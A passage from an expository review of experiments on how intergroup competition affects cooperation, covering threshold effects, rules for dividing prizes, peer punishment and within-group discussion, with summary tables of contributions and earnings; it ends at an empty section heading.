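When a prize goes to the more generous of two groups, members have to compete with the other group and also reach a certain total, called a threshold. Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, point out that earlier experiments introduced both at once. A threshold alone could encourage people to give, because a contribution that takes the group past it earns its members a prize, whether or not anyone else loses. They set out to test what a rival adds to the threshold.

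They ran four studies with 2,828 people recruited online. Participants belonged to groups of ten and made one decision each, about how much of 30 units to give to a pool that would double. Some played this game with no prize. Others could win a prize of 10 units each if their group did one of three things:

- gave more than a rival group, which would then get no prize;
- gave more than another group had given earlier, at no cost to that group;
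- gave more than a randomly chosen benchmark, with no other group involved.

The second and third studies dealt with possible flaws in the design. In the second, participants who faced a threshold learned that it was usually around 200 of the possible 300 units. Knowing this might have encouraged them to give, so in the third study participants without a threshold also learned that groups typically gave 200. The fourth study replaced the money prize with a title, "gold-star contributor". The table shows the average percentage of the endowment that participants gave.

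| | No threshold | Rival group | Another group's earlier total | Random benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 52 | 65 | 70 | – |
| Study 2 | 54 | 72 | 75 | 71 |
| Study 3 | 59 | 74 | 69 | 72 |
| Study 4 (no money prize) | 58 | 71 | 72 | 72 |

All the thresholds raised contributions, but one set by a rival group raised them no more than one set by a random number. This null result is strong because Jordan and colleagues' four studies combined had an 80 percent chance of detecting an additional effect of about 5 percentage points from a rival.

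The rival did change how people felt about outsiders. Participants said how happy they would be if a member of their own group, or of another group, won or lost money in a future study. Every kind of threshold made them care more about their own group, to about the same extent, but only the rival made them care less about the other group. On Jordan and colleagues' scale, regard for outsiders averaged 0.07 with a rival and between 0.13 and 0.17 otherwise. A group that wants more cooperation could therefore get it from a shared target without lowering its members' regard for outsiders.

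The thresholds can't have worked mainly by making generosity profitable, though. Each unit a player gave cost her 0.8 units, so giving 10 cost her 8, and she would profit if she were sure that this would win her the 10-unit prize. Giving 15 would cost her 12, more than the prize was worth, so no purely selfish player would do it. Yet people who faced a threshold gave between 19 and 22 units on average. In a group of ten, one person's contribution was also unlikely to be decisive. And the thresholds had the same effect when the prize was only a title. The experiment shows that a shared target motivates people, but it doesn't show that competition works only through money.

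Jordan and colleagues concluded that earlier experiments contain no positive evidence for a special effect of competition. Their conclusion holds for contests with a prize but is harder to apply to the IPD. The IPD has no threshold, because one more contribution adds the same amount to a player's earnings whether her group is ahead, level or behind. A cash threshold therefore can't explain the doubling in Jerusalem or the 60 percent in the exposed groups in Jena.

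Jordan and colleagues answer that people may treat finishing ahead as a prize in itself, because winners outside the laboratory often gain status and a good reputation. They use this idea to explain experiments such as that of Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, where nothing is at stake when groups compare their results. The answer may be right, but it weakens the objection. If a threshold can be nothing more than the wish to come out ahead of another group, it is hard to distinguish from a competitive motive, and no experiment with a rival group could rule it out.

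Majolo and Romero (2018), in a commentary on *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, object that competition in nature always involves a threshold. A red deer stag's chances of mating depend on how his antlers compare with those of his opponents, so his opponents set the threshold he has to beat. They argue that evolution could not have acted on competition and thresholds separately, and that separating them in a laboratory reveals little about how cooperation evolved. This is a fair point about evolution, but it does not affect the practical finding, because people can set targets without rivals even if animals rarely encounter such targets.

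A more recent experiment offers a direct test, although its purpose was different. In *The effect of intergroup competition outcome on ingroup cooperation*, Belinchón, Polo and colleagues (2024) put 246 young men in Chile into groups of six. Each had 5,000 pesos. If a group contributed more than 18,000 pesos in total, its members received a bonus, and if it fell short they lost whatever they had given. Some groups faced only this threshold. Others were told that they also had to reach it before a group of men from another university, although this rival group did not exist.

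The published first-round figures show that, on average, the men gave 66 percent of their money without a rival and 73 percent with one. That 7-point gap is larger than the one Jordan and colleagues had a good chance of detecting. It may have arisen because the men often knew each other and thought they were facing a real university. But the rival also made the task harder, because a group could reach the threshold and still lose the bonus by being slow, and that alone is a reason to give more.

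Belinchón and colleagues tested how people respond to winning and losing. They told some groups they had won the first round and others they had lost, regardless of what they had contributed. The average contributions, in pesos, were as follows.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No rival, told they had missed the threshold | 3,185 | 3,719 |
| No rival, told they had reached it | 3,440 | 3,403 |
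| Rival, told they had lost | 3,515 | 3,760 |
| Rival, told they had won | 3,761 | 3,898 |

After a defeat, the men gave almost the same amount in the second round whether or not they had a rival. They had been told that their group was only 1,000 pesos short, so each had an obvious reason to give a little more. The rival mattered more after a victory. Winners who expected to face their opponents again gave slightly more than before, while winners without a rival gave slightly less. Belinchón and colleagues interpret this as an effort to protect the status the men had gained, a motive they expected to be strong in men. They did not test women, and two rounds are too few to show whether a winning group would keep giving more.

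### Incentive, motivation and time

The experiments differ too much for us to subtract one result from another, but placing them side by side shows where the large increases occur. The second column shows how much a player loses by giving one unit, and the third shows the percentage that people gave.

| Experiment | Private cost of a unit | Given without a rival | Given with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
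| Bornstein and Ben-Yossef | 0.4 in both | – | about twice as much |
| Weisel and Zultan, payoffs in tables | 0.4 in both | 38 | 42 |
| Weisel and Zultan, harm to individuals | 0.4 in both | 42 | 22 |
| Belinchón and colleagues, first round | same threshold in both | 66 | 73 |
| Jordan and colleagues | 0.8, or less with a prize in reach | 52–59 | 65–74 |
| Cárdenas and colleagues | 0.65, or less if the group's rank improves | 25 | 42–44 |
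| Puurtinen and Mappes | 0.5 without a rival, 0 with one | 25 | 67 |
| Eckel and colleagues | 0.5, less any benefit from surviving | 35 | 92 |

The increases of 40 points or more come from the last two experiments, where a rival made giving free or put future earnings at risk. Where the private cost of giving stayed the same, the effect of a rival ranged from doubling cooperation to halving it. Changed incentives therefore probably account for most of the largest increases. This is a judgement based on the pattern of results rather than a measurement, because no experiment has varied the cost of giving and the presence of a rival independently over many rounds.

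Competition between groups does motivate people to cooperate, but not reliably. *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance* (Bornstein and Erev, 1994) reviewed three of the early experiments and concluded that motivation explained at least part of the increase in cooperation. The exposed groups in Jena support that conclusion. But the effect there depended on a few lines of instructions, and for a group with a prize to win, an impersonal target worked as well as an opponent.

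Incentives also seem to determine how long the increase lasts. In *The Effect of Repeated Play in the IPG and IPD Team Games*, Bornstein, Erev and Goren (1994) compared the IPD, where a contributor always loses money, with a step-level contest, where contributing can pay. People were twice as likely to contribute in the step-level contest, and their contribution rate stayed about the same as the game continued, while contributions in the IPD steadily declined.

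## How the prize is divided

Contributions last longer when they pay, and whether they pay depends on the rule that turns a group's effort into a reward. Most experiments use a version of one of four rules:

- **Winner-take-all:** one group gets the whole prize. The most generous group may win for certain, or the groups may enter a lottery in which each group's chance equals its share of the total effort.
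- **Proportional share:** each group gets a part of the prize equal to its share of the total effort.
- **All-can-win:** every group that reaches a standard earns the bonus, so several groups can succeed at once.
- **Ranking with no prize:** groups learn how they compare, and nothing else changes.

Suppose two groups of four play the public-goods game. Each member starts with 20 tokens, and each group's pool is doubled and shared equally among its members. Members of group A give 12 tokens each and end up with 32, while members of group B give 4 each and end up with 24. A sponsor then adds a prize of 160 tokens, and members split whatever their group receives equally. Under the all-can-win rule, the sponsor reserves 80 tokens for each group and pays a group its 80 if no other group has given more.

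| Rule | Each member of A | Each member of B | All eight together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, A wins (75 percent chance) | 72 | 24 | 384 |
| Lottery, B wins (25 percent chance) | 32 | 64 | 384 |
| Proportional share | 62 | 34 | 384 |
| All-can-win, A ahead | 52 | 24 | 304 |
| All-can-win, B gives as much as A | 52 | 52 | 416 |
| Ranking with no prize | 32 | 24 | 224 |

If nobody had given anything, the eight players' tokens and the sponsor's prize would have totaled 320. Giving added 64 tokens under the lottery and the proportional share. Without the pools, tokens would disappear when players spent them, as in a group contest. The total under those two rules would then drop to 256, 64 less than if nobody had spent anything.

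### A lottery or a share

In the example, the lottery pays each member of A 40 tokens three quarters of the time, or 30 on average, and the proportional share pays her 30 for certain. The earlier formula for a group contest covers both rules, because her group's share of total spending is both her chance of getting the prize in the lottery and the fraction of it she receives under the proportional share. Her average earnings are therefore the same under both rules for any amounts. A risk-neutral player cares only about that average, so theory predicts that each group will spend the same under both rules, a quarter of what the full prize is worth to each member. A player who dislikes risk would prefer the proportional share, so the prediction may not hold for her.

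People don't follow this theory closely. Sheremeta found that they overspend in contests, but that doesn't show whether groups would spend less for a share of the prize, and the experiments below don't compare the two rules directly. The effect of sharing the prize probably depends on why people overspend. It should reduce spending if they enjoy beating the other side outright, because there is no outright winner, but it should make little difference if they spend out of loyalty to their teammates.

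### Sharing inside the winning group

The winners also have to divide the prize among themselves. If they split 160 tokens equally, each member gets 40, whatever she gave. If they split by contribution, a member who gave *x* of her group's *X* tokens gets *x*/*X* of the prize. If the rivals gave *Y*, she can expect

160 × *X*/(*X* + *Y*) × *x*/*X* = 160 × *x*/(*X* + *Y*)

The group's chance of winning cancels out, so a player is in effect competing alone against seven others, including her own teammates. She gets no prize money if she keeps all her tokens.

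Splitting the prize by contribution greatly increases what selfish players spend. If all eight spend *x*, one more token raises a player's expected prize by 160 × 7*x*/(8*x*)², or 17.5/*x*. When spent tokens disappear, she loses the whole token, so she spends 17.5. With an equal split she would spend only 2.5 on average. With doubled pools, she gets half of each token back, so she gives 5 tokens under an equal split and all 20 when the group splits by contribution. The table shows each player's resulting expected earnings.

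| | Nobody gives | Equal split | Split by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent tokens disappear | 40 | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| Doubled pools | 40 | 45 | 60 |

Rewarding individual effort is therefore best when effort produces something and worst when it doesn't. Cárdenas and Mantilla report that competition raised contributions in a public-goods experiment by Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport (2006), which used both ways of splitting a prize.

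Splitting the prize by contribution also requires someone to observe what each member does. Guillen, Merrett and Slonim note in *A new solution for the moral hazard problem in team production* (2013) that this can be too costly or impossible. They designed a scheme that needs only the groups' totals.

### Transfers from the losers

Guillen and colleagues ran their scheme and several variants with 632 students in Sydney, who played in groups of four. Each student had 100 cents a round, and each cent put in the group's pool returned half a cent to every member. After ten ordinary rounds, the students joined new groups for ten more, and the experimenters paired each group with a rival. For every cent one group gave beyond what the other gave, each of its members received 0.75 cents and each member of the other group paid 0.75 cents.

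A member who gives a cent therefore gets back 0.5 cents from the pool and 0.75 cents through the transfer. She profits by 0.25 cents whatever anyone else does, so giving everything is the dominant choice. In Puurtinen and Mappes's design, a member who gave a token got back exactly its value.

Contributions averaged 81 percent under this scheme, compared with 35 percent in the same students' ordinary rounds. In a control condition, where students repeated the ordinary game, contributions fell from 55 to 51 percent. The control students were unusually cooperative from the start, so the changes are more informative than the levels. Since the transfers cancel out, the average student earned about 181 cents a round with a rival and 151 in the control condition.

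Contributions rose only gradually as giving became profitable. They averaged 84 percent when each cent given returned 0.9 cents to the giver, 89 percent when it returned 1.1 cents and 96 percent when it returned 1.75 cents. Guillen and colleagues think that many students also valued what their teammates earned, which would make giving attractive to them even when it lost them money.

Another variant helps show whether a rival motivates people beyond changing what giving costs them. For each cent a member gave, she got back 0.25 cents from the pool and 0.25 cents through the transfer, so giving a cent cost her half a cent and gained her group one cent, as in the ordinary game. Contributions still rose from 38 to 57 percent, and Guillen and colleagues put the effect of competition itself at about 20 percentage points. But the pool in this variant paid out only what members put in, so the extra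 giving did not make members richer on average.

The results also depended on who paid the winners. In one variant, the experimenters paid them and took nothing from the losers. A group that has fallen behind then gains nothing by narrowing the gap, and its members get back only half of each cent they give. Theory predicts that one group will give everything and the other nothing. In the last round, the more generous group in each pair gave an average of 80 percent and the less generous one 23 percent. When the losers paid the winners, the figures were 91 and 71 percent.

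These contributions imply that in the last round, losers earned about 112 cents and winners about 250 with transfers, compared with about 123 and 352 with the outside bonus. The bonus cost the experimenters about 172 cents per winner. In the control condition, contributions had fallen to around 10 percent by the last round, which left students with earnings of about 110 cents. So even the losers who had to pay a transfer were no worse off in that round than students without a rival.

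### Voting on competition

In *Competition, Cooperation, and Collective Choice*, Markussen, Reuben and Tyran (2012) asked whether people would choose to compete. In their experiment, 171 economics students in Copenhagen played in groups of three. Each student had 30 points a round, and each point put in the group's pool returned half a point to every member. When three groups competed, each member of the group that gave most gained 10 points and each member of the group that gave least lost 10, regardless of the size of the gap between the two groups.

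When the experimenters imposed competition, average contributions rose from 13.3 to 23.1 points. This raised average earnings by about 5 points a round, from 36.7 to 41.6. Each last place reduced earnings by 10 points, so a group with a typical increase earned less than it had without competition only if it finished last more often than first, by a margin of more than half the rounds. This happened to four of the 18 groups, because the same groups tended to finish last repeatedly.

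Other students voted on whether to compete in the next eight rounds. About 70 percent of votes were in favour. Under majority rule, competition won 23 of 24 elections. When a majority in every group had to agree, two students could block competition, and it won only 10 of 21. The students voted much the same way under both rules, so the difference came almost entirely from the veto.

Some opponents were right to object, because their groups kept losing, but others misjudged the effect of competition. On average, students expected competition to raise their teammates' contributions by 5.4 points, about half the real increase. They also expected to gain 2.6 points a round from the transfers, although the average player cannot gain from them. Women were 16 percentage points less likely to vote for competition than men with the same expectations. Competition raised contributions by about as much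 when the experimenters imposed it as when students chose it.

### When every group can win

Reuben and Tyran (2008), in *Everyone is a Winner*, tried to avoid creating losers by letting groups tie for first place. They had 150 students play ten rounds without competition and ten in which five groups competed. They cut the earnings of every group that gave less than the leader, rather than paying a bonus. The harshest version took 20 percent from the group in second place and 80 percent from the last. A flat version took half from every group below first place, and a mild version took between 5 and 20 percent.

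A group that has tied for first gains nothing by pulling ahead, so this competition doesn't rule out low contributions. If nobody gives anything, all five groups tie and nobody pays a fine. But full cooperation is also an equilibrium under the harsh and flat fines. With the harsh fines, each player earns 32 tokens a round if everyone gives all 20. A player who then keeps her tokens puts her group in last place and earns 8.8. The mild fines are too small to sustain full cooperation, and selfish players could sustain contributions of at most two thirds of their tokens.

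Contributions rose from 6.3 to 18.4 tokens under the harsh fines, from 8.8 to 17.4 under the flat ones and from 10.0 to 13.7 under the mild ones. Earnings barely changed, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With the harsh fines, players' contributions would have earned them 31 tokens each, but the fines destroyed part of that, leaving the average player with 24.5.

A minority of groups bore most of this loss. Under the harsh and flat fines, about three of the five groups tied for first place in a typical round. Average earnings rose from 27.0 to 30.4 tokens in the best group and fell from 21.8 to 14.2 in the worst.

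Earnings under the harsh fines were still rising when the experiment ended, and in the last five rounds an average of nearly four of the five groups tied for first. A longer experiment might therefore have found a clear gain. The outcome would also be better for an employer who used the same rule and kept the fines, because employees would work more at once and their fines would go to the employer instead of being destroyed.

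### Ranking with no prize

*The Inter-Group Comparison* reports an experiment in which Böhm and Rockenbach had 216 students in Erfurt play 20 rounds in fixed groups. They told all the students their own group's average contribution, and told some of them another group's average as well. There were no fines, bonuses or transfers. Those who could compare their group with another gave about 40 percent more. Each extra token raised their own group's earnings by 0.6 or 1.1 tokens, depending on the version of the game, and did not reduce the other group's earnings.

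Students reacted more strongly to being behind than to being ahead. They raised their next contribution by 0.28 tokens for each token by which their group's average trailed the other group's, and cut it by 0.15 for each token by which it led. But they reacted most strongly to their own teammates. A student who had given one token more than the rest of her group cut her next contribution by 0.67 tokens. Comparison with the other group slowed the decline in generous members' contributions but did not stop it.

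Other experiments are less encouraging. When Guillen and colleagues told groups what another group had given, with no money at stake, contributions fell from 41 to 35 percent, much as they did in the control condition. Eckel and colleagues also found no significant effect of ranking alone. But Markussen and colleagues cite an experiment by Tan and Bolle (2007) in which ranking alone did raise cooperation. *Unity Through Rivalry* suggests that a tournament without a money prize can also change how people cooperate in ways that don't appear in the overall rate. Its players seemed to develop a norm of mutual cooperation and to harshly punish those who broke it.

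In an experiment with 144 students in Bogotá, Cárdenas and Mantilla ranked six groups after every round. For the first ten rounds, rank didn't affect earnings. Students contributed an average of 3.4 of their ten tokens, and contributions fell from 4.5 to 2.4. In the next ten rounds, the experimenters doubled the top group's earnings, paid the bottom group nothing and scaled the others in between. Contributions averaged 7.3 tokens and rose over time. Ranking alone clearly didn't prevent the usual decline, but without unranked sessions to compare with, we can't tell whether it raised contributions.

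The students also saw how their own earnings ranked against everyone else's. In both stages, they gave more after their group ranked low and less after they ranked low themselves. The members who give most earn least within their group, so publishing individual earnings can discourage them from giving, which is what a group ranking is meant to encourage.

Comparisons may also work less well between unequal groups. Böhm, Rockenbach and Zimmermann (2018) studied groups that differed in how much they could gain by cooperating in *United we stand, divided we fall*. Zimmermann (2019) describes the design in *The influence of social comparisons on cooperation and fairness*. The 384 students played in groups of four, and in some pairs of groups a token returned 0.8 to each member of one group but only 0.4 to each member of the other. All students saw the other group's average contribution, but only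 some knew the returns were unequal.

Members of the disadvantaged groups tried not to fall behind whether or not they knew, but those who knew cut their contributions more sharply when teammates gave less than they did. This reaction was strongest among people who felt that the two groups' contributions were not comparable. Total contributions in the disadvantaged groups declined similarly with and without this knowledge, so its effect on how members responded to free-riding was clearer than its effect on the total. Because every group saw a comparison, the experiment can't show whether the disadvantaged groups would have done better without one.

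### Gains for everyone

The changes in earnings in the table below leave out any bonus from the experimenters and, in the Bogotá experiment, the effect of the multipliers. In the experiment by Guillen and colleagues, the figures without competition come from ordinary rounds played by the same students.

| Rule | Percent given without and with the rule | Change in average earnings | The losing group |
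|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer proportional to the gap (Guillen and colleagues) | 35, 81 | +34% | pays the winners |
| Outside bonus for the winners (Guillen and colleagues) | 40, 64 | +17% | pays nothing, but gives little by the end |
| Fixed transfer from last to first (Markussen and colleagues) | 44, 77 | +13% | loses 10 points a member |
| All-can-win, harsh fines (Reuben and Tyran) | 32, 92 | +3% | loses up to 80% of its earnings |
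| All-can-win, flat fines (Reuben and Tyran) | 44, 87 | −2% | loses half its earnings |
| All-can-win, mild fines (Reuben and Tyran) | 50, 69 | −1% | loses up to 20% of its earnings |
| Rank multiplies earnings (Cárdenas and Mantilla) | 34, 73 | +17% | earns nothing |
| Comparison alone (*The Inter-Group Comparison*) | about 40% more with it | higher | loses nothing |

The transfer proportional to the gap produced the largest gain, but none of the rules that moved or destroyed money protected every group, though in theory they could. If all groups gave everything, they would tie, and the average player would earn the most the pools can provide. No group would pay a fine or a transfer, except under the rule that Markussen and colleagues used, which broke ties at random. One group would then still lose 10 points a member each round, but every group could expect to break even on average. Real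 groups came close to giving everything only under the strongest incentives, which also take the most from a group that falls behind. Comparison alone carries no such risk, and it raised earnings overall in Erfurt, but it failed elsewhere, so it is an unreliable way to get groups to give nearly everything.

If spent tokens disappear, as they do in an arms race, dividing the prize by lottery or in proportion to spending makes peace unstable, because a group could take the whole prize with a single token if its rivals spent nothing. An all-can-win bonus removes this temptation and turns the contest into an assurance game, in which the only reason to spend is fear that the other group will. In the example with 80 tokens reserved for each group, two groups that spend nothing both collect their bonus, and neither gains by outspending the other. But if one group spends, the other must match it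 or lose its 80 tokens, so both can get stuck at a high level of spending.

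## Punishment and communication inside competing groups

Peer punishment and discussion both reduce free-riding in a single group. In a contest between groups, though, free-riding limits how much the two sides waste on competing, so reducing it could help each group against its rival and still leave both groups poorer.

### Peer punishment in a contest

Abbink and colleagues tested this possibility with 211 students in Nottingham. Every player received 1,000 points a round and chose how many to spend on a lottery contest, keeping the rest. Each member of the winning side gained another 1,000 points. The players faced the same opponents for 20 rounds and, after each round, saw what every teammate had spent. Some contests matched two individuals, some an individual with a group of four, and some two groups of four. In another version with two groups of four, members could punish their teammates,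 but not their rivals, after each round. Each point spent on punishment took three points from a teammate.

In each of these contests, selfish players should spend a total of 250 points per side, a quarter of what the prize is worth to one member. The option to punish shouldn't change this. Punishing costs money and brings nothing back in the last round, so selfish players wouldn't do it then. Everyone would know this in the round before, so they wouldn't punish then either, and so on back to the first round.

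The table shows the last five rounds. One side won each round, so the average player had 1,500 points before costs. The last column shows what she had left after subtracting her share of her side's spending.

| Contest | Points spent per side | As a percentage of the prediction | Average earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual against individual | 448 | 179 | 1,052 |
| Group against group | 642 | 257 | 1,340 |
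| Group against group with punishment, contest spending only | 1,530 | 612 | 1,118 |
| The same, including the cost of punishment | 2,172 | 869 | 957 |

Over all 20 rounds, the percentages were even higher: 205, 409, 657 and 896. When an individual competed against a group, each side spent about as much as it would have against an opponent of its own kind.

With punishment, the average player gained 500 points a round from the prize but lost 543 trying to win it, so she would have done better if there had been no prize. A group that spent nothing and punished nobody would have lost every contest, but each member would have kept 1,000 points, more than the average player earned by competing.

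Punishment also led members to spend more than was in their group's interest. With this prize, if each group maximised its members' combined earnings, both groups would spend 1,000 points. Groups without punishment spent more than this on average in the first ten rounds, but well below it in the last five. Groups with punishment were still spending about 50 percent more than this in the last five rounds. Even against rivals who spend 1,530 points, a group earns the most by spending about 940.

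Individuals competing against each other spent 45 percent of what they stood to win, compared with 38 percent for groups with punishment and 16 percent for groups without it. People therefore seem to overspend when they compete for a prize, whether or not they belong to a group. Free-riding lowers spending in a group, and punishment raises it again by making four people act more like one contestant.

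Members mostly punished teammates who had spent less than the rest of the group, and the larger the shortfall, the heavier the punishment. The biggest spenders did most of the punishing. Abbink and colleagues had thought that members might also punish teammates for spending too much, since this added to the waste, but spending more than the others brought no extra punishment. Fehr and Gächter found much the same pattern in public-goods games, so people punished low contributions in both settings, even though these reduce total earnings in public-goods games and increase them in contests.

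The threat of punishment led the least active members to contribute more. In groups without punishment, the lowest spender contributed 12 percent as much as the highest, compared with 52 percent in groups with it. Punishment also largely stopped spending from falling over time. Groups without it spent 459 points less per round in the second half of the experiment than in the first, while groups with it spent only 46 points less, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Members kept punishing until the end, each giving up about 40 points a round to do so.

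Each version with two groups had only eight pairs, and the pairs varied a lot. But even the pair that spent the least with punishment spent 1,348 points in the last five rounds, compared with a prediction of 500.

Group members paid more attention to one another than to their rivals. When two individuals competed, each spent about 0.37 points more for every extra point the opponent had spent in the previous round. When two groups competed without punishment, the figure was 0.11 and not statistically significant, so a group that cut its spending could not count on the other side to respond.

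*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* makes the more general point that punishment helps to enforce norms, including harmful ones. In some cultures, for example, people punish those who break norms of sexual purity. This fits the Nottingham results, where the norm was to spend as much as one's teammates and punishment kept spending at a level that hurt everyone.

### Finishing ahead and being better off

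Punishment has a better chance of helping a group when contributions go into a doubled pool, because they are not wasted. *Selfless behaviour brings success for all* (2011), a press release from the Max Planck Society, describes an experiment by Sääksvuori, Mappes and Puurtinen. Groups played a public-goods game for 30 rounds, and the experimenters doubled each pool. Only some groups could punish free-riders. Some groups also competed with another group, and the one with more money in its joint account at the end won. Members of competing groups punished quickly and at their own expense, instead of waiting for a teammate to do it. The main result, reported in the paper *Costly punishment prevails in intergroup conflict*, was that groups with punishment beat groups without it.

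However, punishment may help a group beat its rival without raising its own members' earnings. Abbink and colleagues never matched a group that could punish with one that couldn't, but their figures allow a rough calculation. It assumes that each kind of group would spend what it spent in the last five rounds, whoever its opponent was, which is plausible given how little the groups reacted to each other. The table shows average earnings per member, with the row group's first.

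| | Rivals cannot punish | Rivals can punish |
|---|---|---|
| **Own group cannot punish** | 1,340, 1,340 | 1,135, 1,161 |
| **Own group can punish** | 1,161, 1,135 | 957, 957 |

A group with punishment would win 70 percent of its contests against a group without it and finish slightly ahead. Yet its members would earn more if they gave up punishment, whatever the rivals did. In this contest, a group should therefore want punishment if it cares about its position relative to the other group, but not if it cares about its own income. A group that cannot survive a defeat should also want punishment, because winning is worth much more to it than 1,000 points a member.

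In contests between an attacking and a defending group, peer punishment raised spending on attack more than spending on defence, but it didn't change how often attacks succeeded, according to *In-group defense, out-group aggression, and coordination failures* (2016).

### Whom people punish when they have a rival

Players in a repeated game may punish because they expect their teammates to contribute more afterwards. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, removed this motive by letting people contribute only once and punish only once. They also kept the private cost of contributing the same with and without a rival group, as Bornstein and Ben-Yossef had done.

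Their participants were Dutch students who played online in groups of six. Each student had €2 and could either keep it all or contribute it all. A contribution paid €0.60 to each member of the group, including the giver, so the giver lost €1.40 and the group as a whole gained €1.60. When there was a rival group, each contribution also took €0.60 from each of its six members. Every €0.10 a student spent on punishment reduced a teammate's earnings by €0.30.

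The main experiment had 122 participants. Before it, Rebers and Koopmans ran a pilot with 87 people who could not punish.

| | Single group, low payoffs | Single group, high payoffs | Rival group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed in the pilot, without punishment | 38% | 36% | 70% |
| Contributed in the main experiment | 40% | 43% | 53% |
| Average spent on punishing free-riders | €0.17 | €0.17 | €0.39 |
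| Average spent on punishing contributors | €0.04 | €0.07 | €0.07 |

Students with a rival spent more than twice as much on punishing free-riders, but no more on punishing people who had contributed. Having a rival therefore made them harsher only towards teammates who had let the group down.

The evidence for this is moderate. The increase was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but members of a group had all reacted to the same teammates' choices. Once Rebers and Koopmans allowed for this, chance alone would produce a difference as large about 7 times in 100. The increase also depended on how much students expected their teammates to punish. For each extra €0.10 that a student expected her teammates to spend on punishment, she spent about €0.05 more on punishing free-riders herself in a single group, and about €0.08 more when her group had a rival. When Rebers and Koopmans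 accounted for this stronger reaction, they found no separate effect of the rival. They asked about expectations only after the students had made their decisions, so some students may have assumed that their teammates had acted as they themselves had.

The pilot reproduced the doubling of contributions seen in Jerusalem, which Weisel and Zultan mostly failed to find in Jena. But the larger main experiment, in which everyone knew that punishment would follow, found a gap of only 10 to 13 points, which could be due to chance. Nobody yet knows under what conditions the original effect appears.

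In the game with a rival group, a free-rider kept €2 that would otherwise have been lost to the competition between the two groups. Her choice cost her own group €1.60 and saved the other group €3.60, so the twelve players together were €2 better off. Students punished free-riding most in the game where it most benefited the players as a whole. The groups in Nottingham likewise punished the members who wasted least.

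### Reputation in place of punishment

People can also discourage free-riding by choosing their partners. *Partner Selection and Reputation Signaling Escalate Coalitionary Conflict* reports three experiments in which participants could choose whom to fight alongside. Participants expected people with a cooperative reputation to contribute more to the conflict than people with a selfish one. They also directed more of their help towards their own side when potential partners were watching. Choosing cooperative partners and building a cooperative reputation solved the free-rider problem in producing public goods, but also escalated the conflict and increased the waste.

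This makes an explanation based only on anger at free-riders less likely. The waste grows if the people who cooperate most find one another and then face a rival, even when nobody resents or punishes anyone.

### When aggression pays the aggressor

Punishment had far less effect in *Self-serving intergroup aggression escalates and prevails over parochial cooperation* (2026). In most experiments on conflict between groups, fighting leaves the fighter worse off but helps her group. But in small-scale societies, a few raiders often attack when the risk is low and keep what they take. Their victims may then take revenge on other members of the raiders' group. The study therefore used a game in which people could attack for their own profit as well as make sacrifices for their group.

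In two experiments with 647 and 272 people in Britain, attacks for personal gain were common and increased over time, while few people made sacrifices to help their group fight. The attacks may have increased because people compared themselves with their teammates. Peer punishment largely failed to contain the attacks or promote cooperation within the group.

The result probably differs from the one in Nottingham because raiding is harder to deter than withholding contributions. In a group contest where both sides spend 642 points, a member who withholds one more point saves about 0.6 points on balance. A teammate can cancel this saving by spending only 0.2 points on punishment, so a modest threat is enough to make her contribute. A raider, by contrast, gains from each attack, and punishment has to take away more than the whole gain to stop her. Her potential punishers can also earn money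 by joining the attacks, and seeing a teammate get ahead gives them a reason to do so.

In the Nottingham experiment, members intensified the conflict by punishing one another for fighting too little, whereas a group that wants to stop raids has to punish members for fighting at all. In the other experiment, punishment didn't restrain people who profited from attacking. Neither experiment gives much reason to expect that group members left to themselves will use punishment to keep the peace.

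### Talk within groups

Discussion does not itself destroy money, and it can make a group act almost like a single player. In a repeated intergroup prisoner's dilemma (IPD), such a group can either always fight or hold back as long as its rivals do. Goren and Bornstein tested which strategy groups would choose if their members could talk to each other but not to their rivals.

In one experiment, 120 students in Jerusalem played 60 rounds in pairs of three-person groups, without being told how many rounds there would be. In half of the pairs, members of each group talked among themselves for six minutes before the first round, two minutes before each of the next nine and one minute before each of the rest. These students contributed 63 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those who couldn't talk. Since every contribution lowered the players' combined earnings, talking reduced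 their average earnings.

Outcomes varied widely around the average. Goren and Bornstein sorted the ten pairs that could talk by their earnings in the last 30 rounds, on a scale where 0 is what everyone would earn if all players always contributed and 100 is what they would earn if no one ever did.

| Outcome | Pairs of groups | Earnings in the last 30 rounds | Contribution rate after a round in which no rival contributed |
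|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint | 4 | 85–100 | 4% |
| Something in between | 3 | 26–32 | 82% |
| Nearly full conflict | 3 | 0–11 | 87% |

Groups that reached restraint still retaliated. If a single rival contributed, their own contribution rate rose from 4 to 86 percent in the next round. In the other pairs, members usually contributed even after the rivals had all held back, so at least one of the two groups gave the other no reason to stop.

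In all four pairs that reached restraint, recordings show members of both groups discussing the advantages of nobody contributing, except for one group whose recording was lost. Both groups did so in only one of the other pairs. Members of the groups that reached restraint were also more likely to assume that their rivals had worked out the same solution, and to read a sudden drop in the rivals' contributions as an offer of peace.

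Pairs of groups that reached restraint made competitive remarks about the other side roughly as often as pairs that ended in full conflict. Goren and Bornstein concluded that even very competitive groups can see that restraint serves their own interests.

How groups signalled also mattered. In successful offers, a group went from three contributors to none in a single round, and often held back for at least one more. Smaller cuts failed. In one pair, a group went from three contributors to one, and its rivals did the same. Each group kept a single contributor for some time, until one raised its number, the other followed and the pair drifted back towards conflict.

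Rivals can easily mistake a small cut in a group's contributions for free-riding. If they think the group's cooperation is breaking down, their best response is to attack and win. They have a reason to hold back only if they believe the group could return to full strength. Goren and Bornstein therefore argue that groups need to be cohesive to make peace. Members of the successful groups never said they feared that a teammate would break an agreement, while members of some other groups did, one of them 42 times.

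These comparisons rest on ten pairs, and nobody assigned groups to discuss peace or to trust one another. Goren and Bornstein counted remarks in the first 30 rounds and classified outcomes by the last 30, so the remarks came before the outcomes they were compared with. But some pairs may have settled into peace or conflict early, in which case their discussions partly reflected what was already happening.

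### Why talk more often leads to escalation

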